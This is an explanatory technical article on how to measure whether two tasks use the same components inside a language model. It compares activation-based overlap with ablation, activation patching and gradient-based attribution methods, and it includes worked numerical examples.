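# Activation Overlap and Causal-Importance Overlap: Comparing What Two Tasks Use Inside a Language Model

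## Being active on a task and being needed for it

Activation overlap and causal-importance overlap both measure how much two tasks use the same components of a language model. Activation overlap is the share of components that are active on both tasks, whatever their effect on the output. Causal-importance overlap is the share of components whose removal or replacement changes the output on both tasks. The two measures often differ because a component can be active throughout a task without contributing to the answer.

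A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The more likely the token is to come next, the higher its logit. Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each position separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) follows the standard description, in which every head and block reads from a shared channel, the residual stream, and adds its output back into it, so any component can influence any later one.

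A component is any part of the model that the analyst chooses to measure or disable separately. It may be a head, a whole MLP block, one neuron inside a block, or a sparse-autoencoder feature, which is a recurring pattern of activity identified by an auxiliary network. This choice greatly affects how many components there are to study. The models in Li and Subramani's main comparison have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A component's activation is the number, or list of numbers, that it outputs on a particular input. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stay the same.

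Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a new task or suppress an unwanted behaviour. Reuse here means that the new task relies on components that already did related work. When this happens, training may go faster, but it may also disturb whatever else depends on those components. Someone who could predict reuse from the pretrained model would know, before fine-tuning it, which other abilities to monitor.

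Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, show on a small scale how useful such a forecast might be. They trained two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks, copying either the first or the last token of a short string. Worked examples in the prompt indicated which rule applied. Some models saw the two tasks in equal proportion throughout, while others started on a 90:10 mixture that gradually became even. They then fine-tuned every model to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Models that started on the uneven mixture learned this with little spillover, whereas models trained on the even mixture also refused the task they should have kept, especially early in fine-tuning.

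The pretrained models already differed in a way that fits this result. In the even-mixture models, disabling the second layer's attention cut accuracy to 51.9% on copying the first token and 42.9% on copying the last, roughly what a model would get by choosing between the two rules at random. In the uneven-mixture models, it cut copy-first accuracy to 2.06% but left copy-last accuracy at 99.1%. Fine-tuning later built refusal into the components that had mattered most beforehand. These are tiny networks, and only 22 of the 100 even-mixture models learned both tasks well enough to enter the comparison. Bruijns and colleagues also explained the spillover only after the fact, although the disabling experiment needed only the pretrained model.

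### How to test whether a task needs a component

To measure activation overlap, an analyst only has to record the model's activations on prompts from both tasks, list the components whose activation passes some threshold on each task, and compare the lists. This doesn't show whether the output depended on any of those activations. To test that, the analyst has to change an activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes too. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses the word "counterfactual" for any activation that a component would not normally have on the given input. The common methods differ mainly in which counterfactual they insert.

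Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or another fixed value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that the choice between zero and an average matters. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, traces how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Much of the later work also uses this task, called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on an earlier one's usual output as a constant offset. Mean-ablation, which inserts the average over a set of reference prompts, removes only what varies across those prompts, such as which name a head outputs, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it outputs a name.

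Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the model. The analyst writes a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differ only in the detail that decides the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
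2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat for the next component.

A component that responds only to something both prompts share, such as being in English, has the same activation in both runs. Copying that activation from one run into the other changes nothing, so patching doesn't identify the component. Patching also requires one run per component, which is slow in a large model, so many analysts use gradient-based estimates of patching effects instead.

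The copying can go in either direction. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the answer, and copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not interchangeable. If the answer requires two components together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough on its own, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one brings the answer back.

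Every method ends with one list of components per task. The usual way to compare two lists is the Jaccard index, the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score is 1 when the two lists are identical and 0 when they share nothing. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI in GPT-2 Medium with a task in which the model must name the colour of one of three listed objects. Among the attention heads that mattered most under a form of patching, 25 served both tasks, four served only IOI and three served only the colour task, so the overlap is 25/32, or 78%. Whether 78% is high depends partly on how many heads two lists of this length would share by chance.

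### Four cases

For any one task, a component falls into one of four cases.

| Case | Does the component become active? | What happens when it alone is zeroed? |
|---|---|---|
| Active and needed | Yes | The output changes |
| Active but not needed | Yes | The output stays the same |
| Active, with a backup | Yes | The output changes little, because other components make up the loss |
| Inactive | No | The output stays the same |

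Both overlaps include components that are active and needed on both tasks. In Merullo and colleagues' comparison, these include the mover heads, which copy a name from the prompt into the prediction in IOI and a colour in the other task.

The same comparison includes components that are active but not needed. In IOI, three "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. These heads are also active on the colour task, but there they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. Replacing their activations on the colour task improved the model's margin for the right answer by 1 to 3%. An activation count therefore includes these heads for both tasks, while a causal count includes them only for IOI, unless its threshold is low enough to catch a small harmful effect. The heads can still be made useful on the colour task, since forcing them to attend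 to the wrong colours raised accuracy from 49.6% to 81.5%.

Components that are active on a task but not needed for it may be common. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, zeroed combinations of units in a small network that answers 36 kinds of question about animals. A unit's activation correlated with its importance to a task (0.66), yet many highly active units had little importance. They also distinguish units needed for a task from units that interfere with it. Both kinds affect the output, so a list of causally important units that ignores the direction of the effect will mix them.

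A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing in the intact model, because other components can compensate for its removal. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads they had identified as moving the name in IOI, the model's margin for the right name fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads had compensated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters completing factual statements. After they replaced the output of one attention layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit where the effect was strongest. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*,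 extended the finding to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. They found that the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

Researchers disagree about what a backup component does in the intact model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it is already active as a counterweight, pushing against the main signal, and that ablation releases it rather than switching it on. They gradually weakened the signal in four models judging statements true or false. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 responded nearly in proportion, and 52 of those were counterweights. In IOI, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded the same way, and all seven were counterweights. These results cover only one task and one circuit in GPT-2 small, so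 the older view that backups are dormant until ablation may still hold elsewhere. Where Ahmad and colleagues are right, a backup counts as an active component even before ablation and has a negative effect of its own.

Duplication can also make a component look unimportant when it is ablated, even if nothing downstream compensates for the loss. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a model in which many units carry the distinction between function words and content words. Ablating one of these units barely changed the predictions, but removing the whole pattern from the layer's output harmed them 148 times as much as removing a random pattern of the same size.

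Zero-ablating a component that is inactive on a task doesn't change the output. Mean-ablation can set the component to a value above zero, in effect switching it on, and any change in the output then reflects activity that the task never involved.

### A worked example with six units

Suppose tasks A and B both consist of true-or-false questions, and the right answer is "true" on task A and "false" on task B. The score is the logit of the right answer. It is the sum of six units' contributions.

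| Unit | Active on A | Active on B | Adds to score A | Adds to score B | On corrupted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | +1 | +1 | Falls to zero |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | +1 | −1 | Falls to zero |
| 4 | Yes | No | +1 | 0 | Falls to zero |
| 5 | No | Yes | 0 | +2 | Falls to zero |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | +3 | +3 | Unchanged |

Unit 3 can be pictured as raising "true" and lowering "false", which helps on task A and hurts on task B. Unit 6 raises both words equally on any input. The clean scores are 6 on task A and 5 on task B. On corrupted inputs, both scores fall to 3, which is the amount unit 6 contributes.

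| Measure | List for A | List for B | On both | On either | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Zero-ablation | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Patching | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Patching, effects must share a sign | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Excluding unit 1, which fires on both tasks but affects neither score, lowers the overlap from 0.67 to 0.60. Excluding unit 6 as well lowers it to 0.50. Zero-ablation counts unit 6 because zeroing it takes 3 points off each score. Patching doesn't count it because its activation is the same on clean and corrupted inputs. Unit 6 should count if the question is which units both tasks need to reach their usual scores, but not if the question is which units help tell a right answer from a wrong one.

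The last drop, to 0.25, comes from unit 3. Patching it changes both scores, so it stays on both lists, but score A falls from 6 to 5 while score B rises from 5 to 6. Once the effects must agree in sign, the two lists share only unit 2. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, measured something similar in real models. They gave each model the same facts about a small network of points and changed only the question, from whether a two-step path exists to whether a direct link does. In one model, a slight push on an early attention head moved a later head by −0.0145 units per unit of push under the path question and by +0.001 under the link question. This is a milder case than unit 3, because the second value is close to zero and both values measure the effect on a later head rather than on the answer. It still shows that the same head can act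 differently when only the task changes.

Mean-ablation could give almost any of these results, depending on the reference prompts. Averaging over corrupted inputs gives the same lists as patching. Averaging over task A's own clean inputs leaves every unit's activation unchanged, so no unit appears to be needed for task A. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved some of the information the task depends on.

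Causal-importance overlap can also be higher than activation overlap. If unit 1 fired only on task A, activation overlap would be 3/6 = 0.50, while zero-ablation would still give a causal-importance overlap of 0.60. Excluding components that are active but not needed lowers the index when they are active on both tasks and raises it when they are active on only one.

The example so far has no backups because the score is a plain sum. Suppose a seventh unit, normally off, adds 1 to the score on either task whenever unit 2 turns off on a clean input. Activation overlap stays at 0.67, but zeroing unit 2 no longer changes the score, so unit 2 drops off both causal lists. The index falls to 2/4 = 0.50 by zero-ablation and to 1/3 = 0.33 by patching, and to zero if the effects must share a sign, although both tasks still use unit 2. Patching in the opposite direction does detect unit 2, because copying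 its clean activation into a corrupted run raises the score from 3 to 4 on both tasks.

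## Measuring which components activate on both tasks

To measure which components activate on both tasks, the analyst has to choose which prompts to run, which token positions to record, how to combine activations across tokens and prompts into one number per component, how high that number must be for the component to count as active, and which formula to use to compare the two lists of active components. None of these choices has a standard setting, and together they can change the overlap score as much as the choice of tasks does.

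### The overlapping rate of activated neurons

*On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives one of the simplest versions of this measurement. Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of artificial tokens placed before the input. Each task has its own soft prompt, and Su and colleagues wanted to know when one task's prompt would work on another.

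Their components were MLP neurons. They treated a neuron's output as max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, and counted the neuron as active if the output was above zero. They ran the model on the soft prompt alone, with no example from the task, and recorded the position from which the model produces its answer. Writing 1 for each active neuron and 0 for each inactive one in the top three layers gives a long vector, the activation state AS(P) of prompt P. The overlapping rate of activated neurons is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

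ON(P₁, P₂) = AS(P₁) · AS(P₂) / (‖AS(P₁)‖ ‖AS(P₂)‖)

Because the vectors hold only zeros and ones, the top line counts the neurons active on both tasks, and each length in the bottom line is the square root of the number active on one task. If A and B are the two lists, the formula becomes:

ON = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

The overlapping rate is never lower than the Jaccard index, which is a different measure. In the six-unit example above, where each task activates five units and they share four, the overlapping rate is 0.80 and the Jaccard index is 0.67. The gap grows when the lists differ in length. If one task activates 400 neurons and the other activates only 100 of those, the overlapping rate is 0.50 and the Jaccard index is 0.25.

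In RoBERTa-large, a model with 330 million parameters, soft prompts for different tasks had an average overlap rate of 21.4%. Two prompts for the same task, trained from different random starting points, reached only 39.4%. In the much larger T5-XXL, the rates were 46.1% for different tasks and 62.0% for the same task. The same-task rate is a practical ceiling, so 46% in one model can mean less overlap, relative to that ceiling, than 30% in another. The overlap rate also correlated moderately with how well one task's soft prompt worked on another task. Leaving out the task's examples keeps their wording from inflating the score, but the analyst must train a soft prompt for every task.

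A neuron that barely fires counts as much in this formula as one that fires strongly. Wu, Jiang and Lian (2024), in *Mitigate Negative Transfer with Similarity Heuristic Lifelong Prompt Tuning*, kept the activation values and took the cosine of those. The same calculation works on average activations. If aᵢ and bᵢ are component i's mean activations on the two tasks, then:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

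Wu and colleagues also ran each input without the soft prompt and set to zero every neuron that was already active, leaving only activity that the soft prompt brought about. However, this also discards any neuron that was slightly active without the soft prompt and became ten times more active with it.

### What counts as active

A threshold at zero works only if neurons are often exactly zero. Many recent models use smoother activation functions, such as SwiGLU, whose outputs can be negative and are almost never exactly zero, so this threshold would count nearly all neurons as active on both tasks. The usual alternative is to rank components by activation size and count a fixed share of the highest-ranked ones as active.

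Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, did this to fit language models onto small devices by loading only the most active neurons. They scored neuron n by adding up the size of its activation over all tokens t:

sₙ = Σₜ |aₙ(t)|

They then kept the top 40% of each layer. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the lists for question answering, summarisation and translation overlapped by 68 to 72%, compared with the 40% expected for two random lists of this length. Kabakibo and colleagues also report an overlap of only 24 to 26% between top-40% lists for different tasks, which they take as evidence that each task has its own neurons. Different denominators may explain much of the gap between these results. If the lower figure is a share of the whole layer, 26% of the layer is 65% of a list that holds 40% of it. If it is instead a Jaccard index, it is what random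 lists would give. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about specialisation, so a report of activation overlap should always state the denominator.

Adding up activation sizes across tokens gives the same score to a neuron that outputs 100 on one token in a hundred and a neuron that outputs 1 on all of them. A frequency rule separates the two. Kabakibo and colleagues apply one while the model is running, listing the most active neurons for each token of the prompt and then keeping those that appear on the most lists. This favours neurons that are active throughout a task, but it can miss one that fires only on the decisive word.

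The loosest rule counts a component as active if it fires anywhere in a prompt. This rule is nearly useless for long prompts, because a component that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 63% of 100-token prompts.

### Which tokens and which components

Averaging over every token mixes activations from reading the question with those from answering it, and most of the tokens belong to the reading. Recording only the last token before the answer focuses on the point where the model has to produce an answer, but misses work it finished earlier, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to. Restricting the layers has a similar effect. Su and colleagues used the top three layers because those are more specific to the task, so their rate gives little information about shared early processing.

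The choice of component also affects the measured overlap. Several of the studies below use the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer, which they call units. Units in the same position after layers 10 and 11 count as two components, but both may have nearly the same value because each layer only adds to the stream. One persistently active position can therefore appear many times in a list of active components.

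MLP neurons don't have this problem, but a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so two tasks can activate it for unrelated reasons. Sparse-autoencoder features are meant to separate these responses, but the list then depends on the autoencoder as well as the model, because different autoencoders divide the same activity into different features.

### Comparing each task with a control condition

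Brain-imaging researchers face the same difficulty, since much of the brain is active during any task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, describe the standard solution. Researchers record brain activity under two conditions, only one of which involves the ability being studied, and look for areas that respond differently. To find language areas, they compare people's responses to sentences with their responses to lists of non-words. Some neuroscientists think the field relies too heavily on this kind of evidence.

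AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, carried the method over to language models. They presented 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words and recorded the residual-stream units, of which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072. For each unit they computed Welch's t-statistic, which divides the difference between the two average activation sizes by the uncertainty in that difference:

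t = (m_S − m_N) / √(v_S/n_S + v_N/n_N)

Here m is the mean, v the variance and n the number of prompts, for sentences (S) and non-words (N). The units with the highest t, often the top 1%, form the model's "language network".

The contrast excludes a unit that is active on everything, because its two averages are nearly equal. Suppose one unit averages 50.1 on sentences and 50.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 5, which gives a t of about 0.2. Another averages 0.8 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a t of about 11. Ranking units by the size of their activations would put the first unit ahead, but the contrast keeps only the second.

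The choice of control also determines which other units the contrast removes. Sentences differ from non-words in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, so contrasting them can't show which of these a unit responds to. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used much closer controls to find units involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. In one pair of prompts, a glitch turns a fair offer in a bargaining game into an insulting one, and the other player rejects it. The target prompt asks what that player believes, and the control asks how much money the player ends up with. Both prompts tell the story in the same words, so units that respond to the characters, the money or the layout cancel out.

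A control can also be too similar to the task being studied. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for mathematical units by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. This contrast would miss a unit that adds numbers equally in both conditions, even though that unit is mathematical. Their theory-of-mind contrast had only ten stories on each side, and the units they selected mattered no more to the tasks than the least active ones did. They concluded that such contrasts need broader sets of prompts.

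Using several control sets can guard against the quirks of a single one. Tsvilodub and colleagues computed t for every pairing of a target set with a control set and gave each unit its lowest value, so a unit scores well only if it does so in every comparison. The units selected by this stricter rule and by the ordinary one overlapped by half for one prompt collection and by two-thirds for another. The stricter lists were less stable. When they selected units on 90% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the ordinary lists held up in at least eight of ten rounds and the stricter ones in five to seven.

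Contrast studies also differ in how many units they keep. Keeping a fixed 1% makes every list the same length, even for a task with hardly any selective units. *TopoLM* (2024), which tests a language model with a brain-like spatial layout, instead keeps every unit whose preference for sentences is statistically significant after correction for the number of units tested. The length of the list then reflects how many units are selective, but it also grows with the number of prompts, because more data makes smaller differences significant. Tsvilodub and colleagues combine the two rules by keeping significant units up to a limit of 1%.

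Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used contrasts to measure overlap directly in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They tested seven models on 67 points of English grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences for each point. The sentences in a pair differ only in whether they are grammatical. Lists of units from two halves of the same data shared 63% to 95% of their units, while lists for different points of grammar shared 0.05% to 86%. No unit in any model appeared on all 67 lists.

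To check whether sentence templates or unusually large units could produce such stable lists, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only the grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random and repeated the procedure. The overlap between halves fell to 1.03%, about what random lists would give. In a second control, they swapped nouns or verbs, which changed a sentence's meaning but not its grammar. The units that responded to the swap overlapped by 13.33% with those for grammatical agreement. The units for different kinds of agreement overlapped with one another by 15 to 23%, which is only slightly higher at the low end.

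The main published procedures differ at almost every step:

| Work | Components | Tokens recorded | Rule for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | MLP neurons, top three layers | The position that produces the answer | Output above zero |
| Kabakibo and colleagues | MLP neurons | All, added up | Top 40% of each layer |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Residual-stream units | Last in the sentence | Top 1% by contrast |
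| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Residual-stream units | Last before the answer | Significant contrast, at most 1% |

One drawback of contrasts is that they remove units required for both the task and the control, including most of those the model uses to read the prompt. The overlap between two contrast lists is therefore the share of units that are selectively active on both tasks, which is narrower than activation overlap as defined at the start. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compare the absolute values of activations, so a unit that switches from −3 to +3 between conditions looks unresponsive.

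### How activation lists go wrong

Units that are active on everything inflate a plain activation overlap the most. In Kabakibo and colleagues' comparison, about 60% of the listed neurons were common to all three tasks. An analyst can identify these shared units by adding a third, unrelated task, then report the overlap with and without them.

Prompt format has a similar effect. Two sets of multiple-choice questions share their option letters, line breaks and instructions, and these may activate the same components whatever the questions are about. Conversely, one task in two formats can activate different components. Putting both tasks and an unrelated third task into one template helps separate the effects of format and content, because any overlap with the third task can't come from shared content.

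Shared vocabulary is harder to remove, since questions about physics mention objects and questions about people mention feelings. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which compares neurons across 46 tasks. They ranked neurons by estimated effect on the answer rather than by activity, but shared vocabulary could still affect the overlaps. They therefore repeated the comparison in GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2 the overlaps separated language from everything else but did not separate physical, social and formal reasoning from one another, whereas in six much larger models they did. Vocabulary alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the finer grouping. But GPT-2 may also represent word meanings more crudely, so the separate controls that Han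 and colleagues ran for similarity of meaning are also needed.

A few very large activations can dominate any measure that depends on activation size. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found activations up to 100,000 times larger than the rest, whose values stay largely constant whatever the input. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in just two dimensions of the residual stream, and only on the starting token and the first full stop or line break. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations also stay largely constant across tasks in Qwen3-4B, which has no special starting token.

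Suppose two mean activation vectors have 4,096 entries each. One entry is 1,000 in both, and the others are all about 1 in size but unrelated between the tasks. The cosine is still 0.996. A yes-or-no list of active units is distorted much less, because the large value adds only one unit to the list. Dropping these large entries or rescaling every unit by its usual range fixes the problem for cosines. Recording only the last token often avoids them too, unless that token is the prompt's first line break.

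The model depends on these values even though they carry no information about the task. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which setting them to zero severely damages performance, while replacing them with their average does little harm. They behave like unit 6 in the worked example.

Most sparse autoencoder features fire rarely, but some are dense, meaning that they fire on a large share of tokens. In GPT-2 small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes one feature that is stronger later in the text and active on about 40% of tokens, another that is stronger earlier and active on about 35%, and one for repetition that is active on about 20%. Two tasks with long prompts will share the first feature simply because their prompts are long.

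Dense features seem to reflect something real in the model, so deleting them would discard real activity. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the part of the residual stream that dense features describe and trained new autoencoders on the rest. Few new dense features appeared, which is good evidence against treating them as training errors. Some dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* conjectured were the result of faulty training. Whatever their origin, each pair describes a single direction with two features, so it can count twice in an overlap. Weighting each feature by how much more often it fires on the task than on ordinary text reduces the influence of dense features without deleting them.

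## Measuring which components both tasks need

Every causal test replaces a component's activation and measures the change in the output. Ablation and patching rerun the model with the replacement, whereas attribution methods estimate the change from gradients. The choice of replacement determines what can appear on a task's list of important components, and the gradient estimates add errors. Both affect the overlap between two tasks' lists.

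### Zero, mean and resample ablation

As the worked example showed, zero ablation makes constant background components such as unit 6 look important, and the result of mean ablation depends on the choice of reference prompts. Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another real prompt, so it tests whether the output depends on anything in that activation that differs between the two prompts.

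*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) relays the argument for resampling that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could actually produce. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 and 10 equally often has an average of 5, a value that later layers may never have received. If the output then changes, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the loss of anything useful. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) take this concern seriously for zeros but consider averages a reasonable substitute for resampling in practice. Another option, optimal ablation, inserts a constant trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible.

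Ahmad and colleagues place all these replacements on one scale. Take two statements that differ only in whether they are true. Let m be the midpoint of a component's activations on the two, and let Δ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. Inserting the value v then gives a "dose" of:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the component's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values for the two statements, and −1 replaces it with the activation from the other statement.

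Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −3, which moves its output twice as far as swapping in its value from the false statement would. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +3, which exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Mean-ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but the dose can still be large for a pair with a small Δ. A neuron may therefore get different ablation scores on two tasks just because its usual activity level differs between them.

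Ablation can also target how an attention head weights tokens rather than what it outputs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does this by making a head spread its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. The head can still move information from these tokens, but it can't give some of them more weight than others.

### Patching in both directions

Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run is often called noising, and copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising. Noising is resample ablation in which the replacement activation comes from a carefully chosen input. The two directions differ in the cases of joint and alternative causes described earlier, and also in how they treat early and late components.

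Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds both the head and the neuron, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough because it already reflects the head's output, but restoring the head alone doesn't help while "Peace" is still corrupted. Two tasks that share their early processing but finish differently could therefore overlap less under denoising than under noising.

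Automated searches that remove components one by one can make such omissions worse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a case with two components that are both required. A denoising search restores the first, but this changes nothing, so the search discards it as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring the second then brings the answer back, so the search keeps only that one. Which component it keeps depends on the order of the search, so two tasks that use the same pair could have a different component of the pair in each circuit. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines the circuits from both directions to avoid losing components this way.

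Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component. Path patching restricts the change to one receiving component to test a particular connection. Unlike ordinary patching, it can show whether one component affects the output through another, or affects it directly while the other strengthens or weakens its signal. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, denoised whole attention heads one at a time on the indirect object task (IOI) and found only one of the three main heads that move the name. They concluded that recovering the full circuit also requires path patching and manual inspection.

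### Attribution patching

Testing components one at a time is slow, so attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Let L(a) be the output score when one component has activation a and the rest of the model runs as usual on the clean prompt. Patching in the corrupted activation a′ changes the score by L(a′) − L(a). A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new score by following a straight line from the clean one:

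L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Subtracting L(a) gives the attribution score:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the model gives this gradient for every component. If an activation falls from 2 to 0 and its gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect on the score is −2 × 0.5 = −1. For an activation made of many numbers, the analyst multiplies each difference by its gradient and adds the results.

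In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda derived the formula for denoising, so the gradient there comes from the corrupted run. Whichever run the gradient comes from, the estimate is meant to approximate the result of patching. Nanda expected it to work for small activations, such as the output of one head, and to fail for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He also proposed using it to choose which components to patch properly. Including an unimportant component then does little harm, because patching will show that it is unimportant, but missing an important one is worse because nobody will test it.

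Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for such misses in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes. The first is saturation. When only one score feeding an attention head varies, the head's attention weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, but the gradient at 8 is only 0.0003, so attribution patching predicts a fall of about 0.003. The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the model.

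The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise the score directly by 1.0 and lower it by 0.9 through later components, for a true effect of 0.1. If the estimate overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues addressed this by repeating the backward pass, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. When this blocks one of the opposing routes, the two no longer cancel. The correction matters less when averaging over many prompts, because near-perfect cancellations tend to occur only on particular prompts.

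Even the improved method can miss components. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and use the results to set an upper limit on the effect of any the ranking missed. This check is valuable in an overlap study because one missed component can make a shared mechanism look like a difference between the tasks.

### Edges and integrated gradients

Two tasks may use the same components but connect them differently. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connections. For an edge from component u to component v, let z be u's output on the clean prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one. The score is:

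EAP(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇ᵥL(x)

Here ∇ᵥL(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input on the clean prompt x. The loss is usually the negative of the task score. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges, so testing them all by hand is slow even in a small model.

EAP has the same weakness with flat gradients. For example, suppose a unit adds its activation to the task score, but never more than 1. Its activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, so patching lowers the score from 1 to 0. But at 3, a small change in activation doesn't affect the score, so the gradient and the unit's estimated importance are both zero. Measuring the gradient on the corrupted prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the gradient there is 1 and the estimate becomes 3, which is three times too large.

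Hanna and colleagues repaired this by combining EAP with integrated gradients, an existing method for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. The combined method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings (the numbers that represent the input tokens) of the corrupted prompt x′ and the clean prompt x in m steps. It then averages the gradients along the way:

EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

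Suppose the capped unit's activation rises evenly from 0 to 3 as the prompt is blended. With five steps, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimated change in the task score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true change is −1. With 100 steps the estimate would be −0.99, but five steps, the number Hanna and colleagues used, are enough to keep the estimate from being zero.

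They then compared the estimates with real patching of each edge in GPT-2 small on six tasks. On every task, EAP-IG's estimates had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the real patching results, and plain EAP's correlation was lower. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and plain EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG was better at identifying roughly the top 50 edges. Since most edges hardly matter, its circuits usually preserved more of the model's performance.

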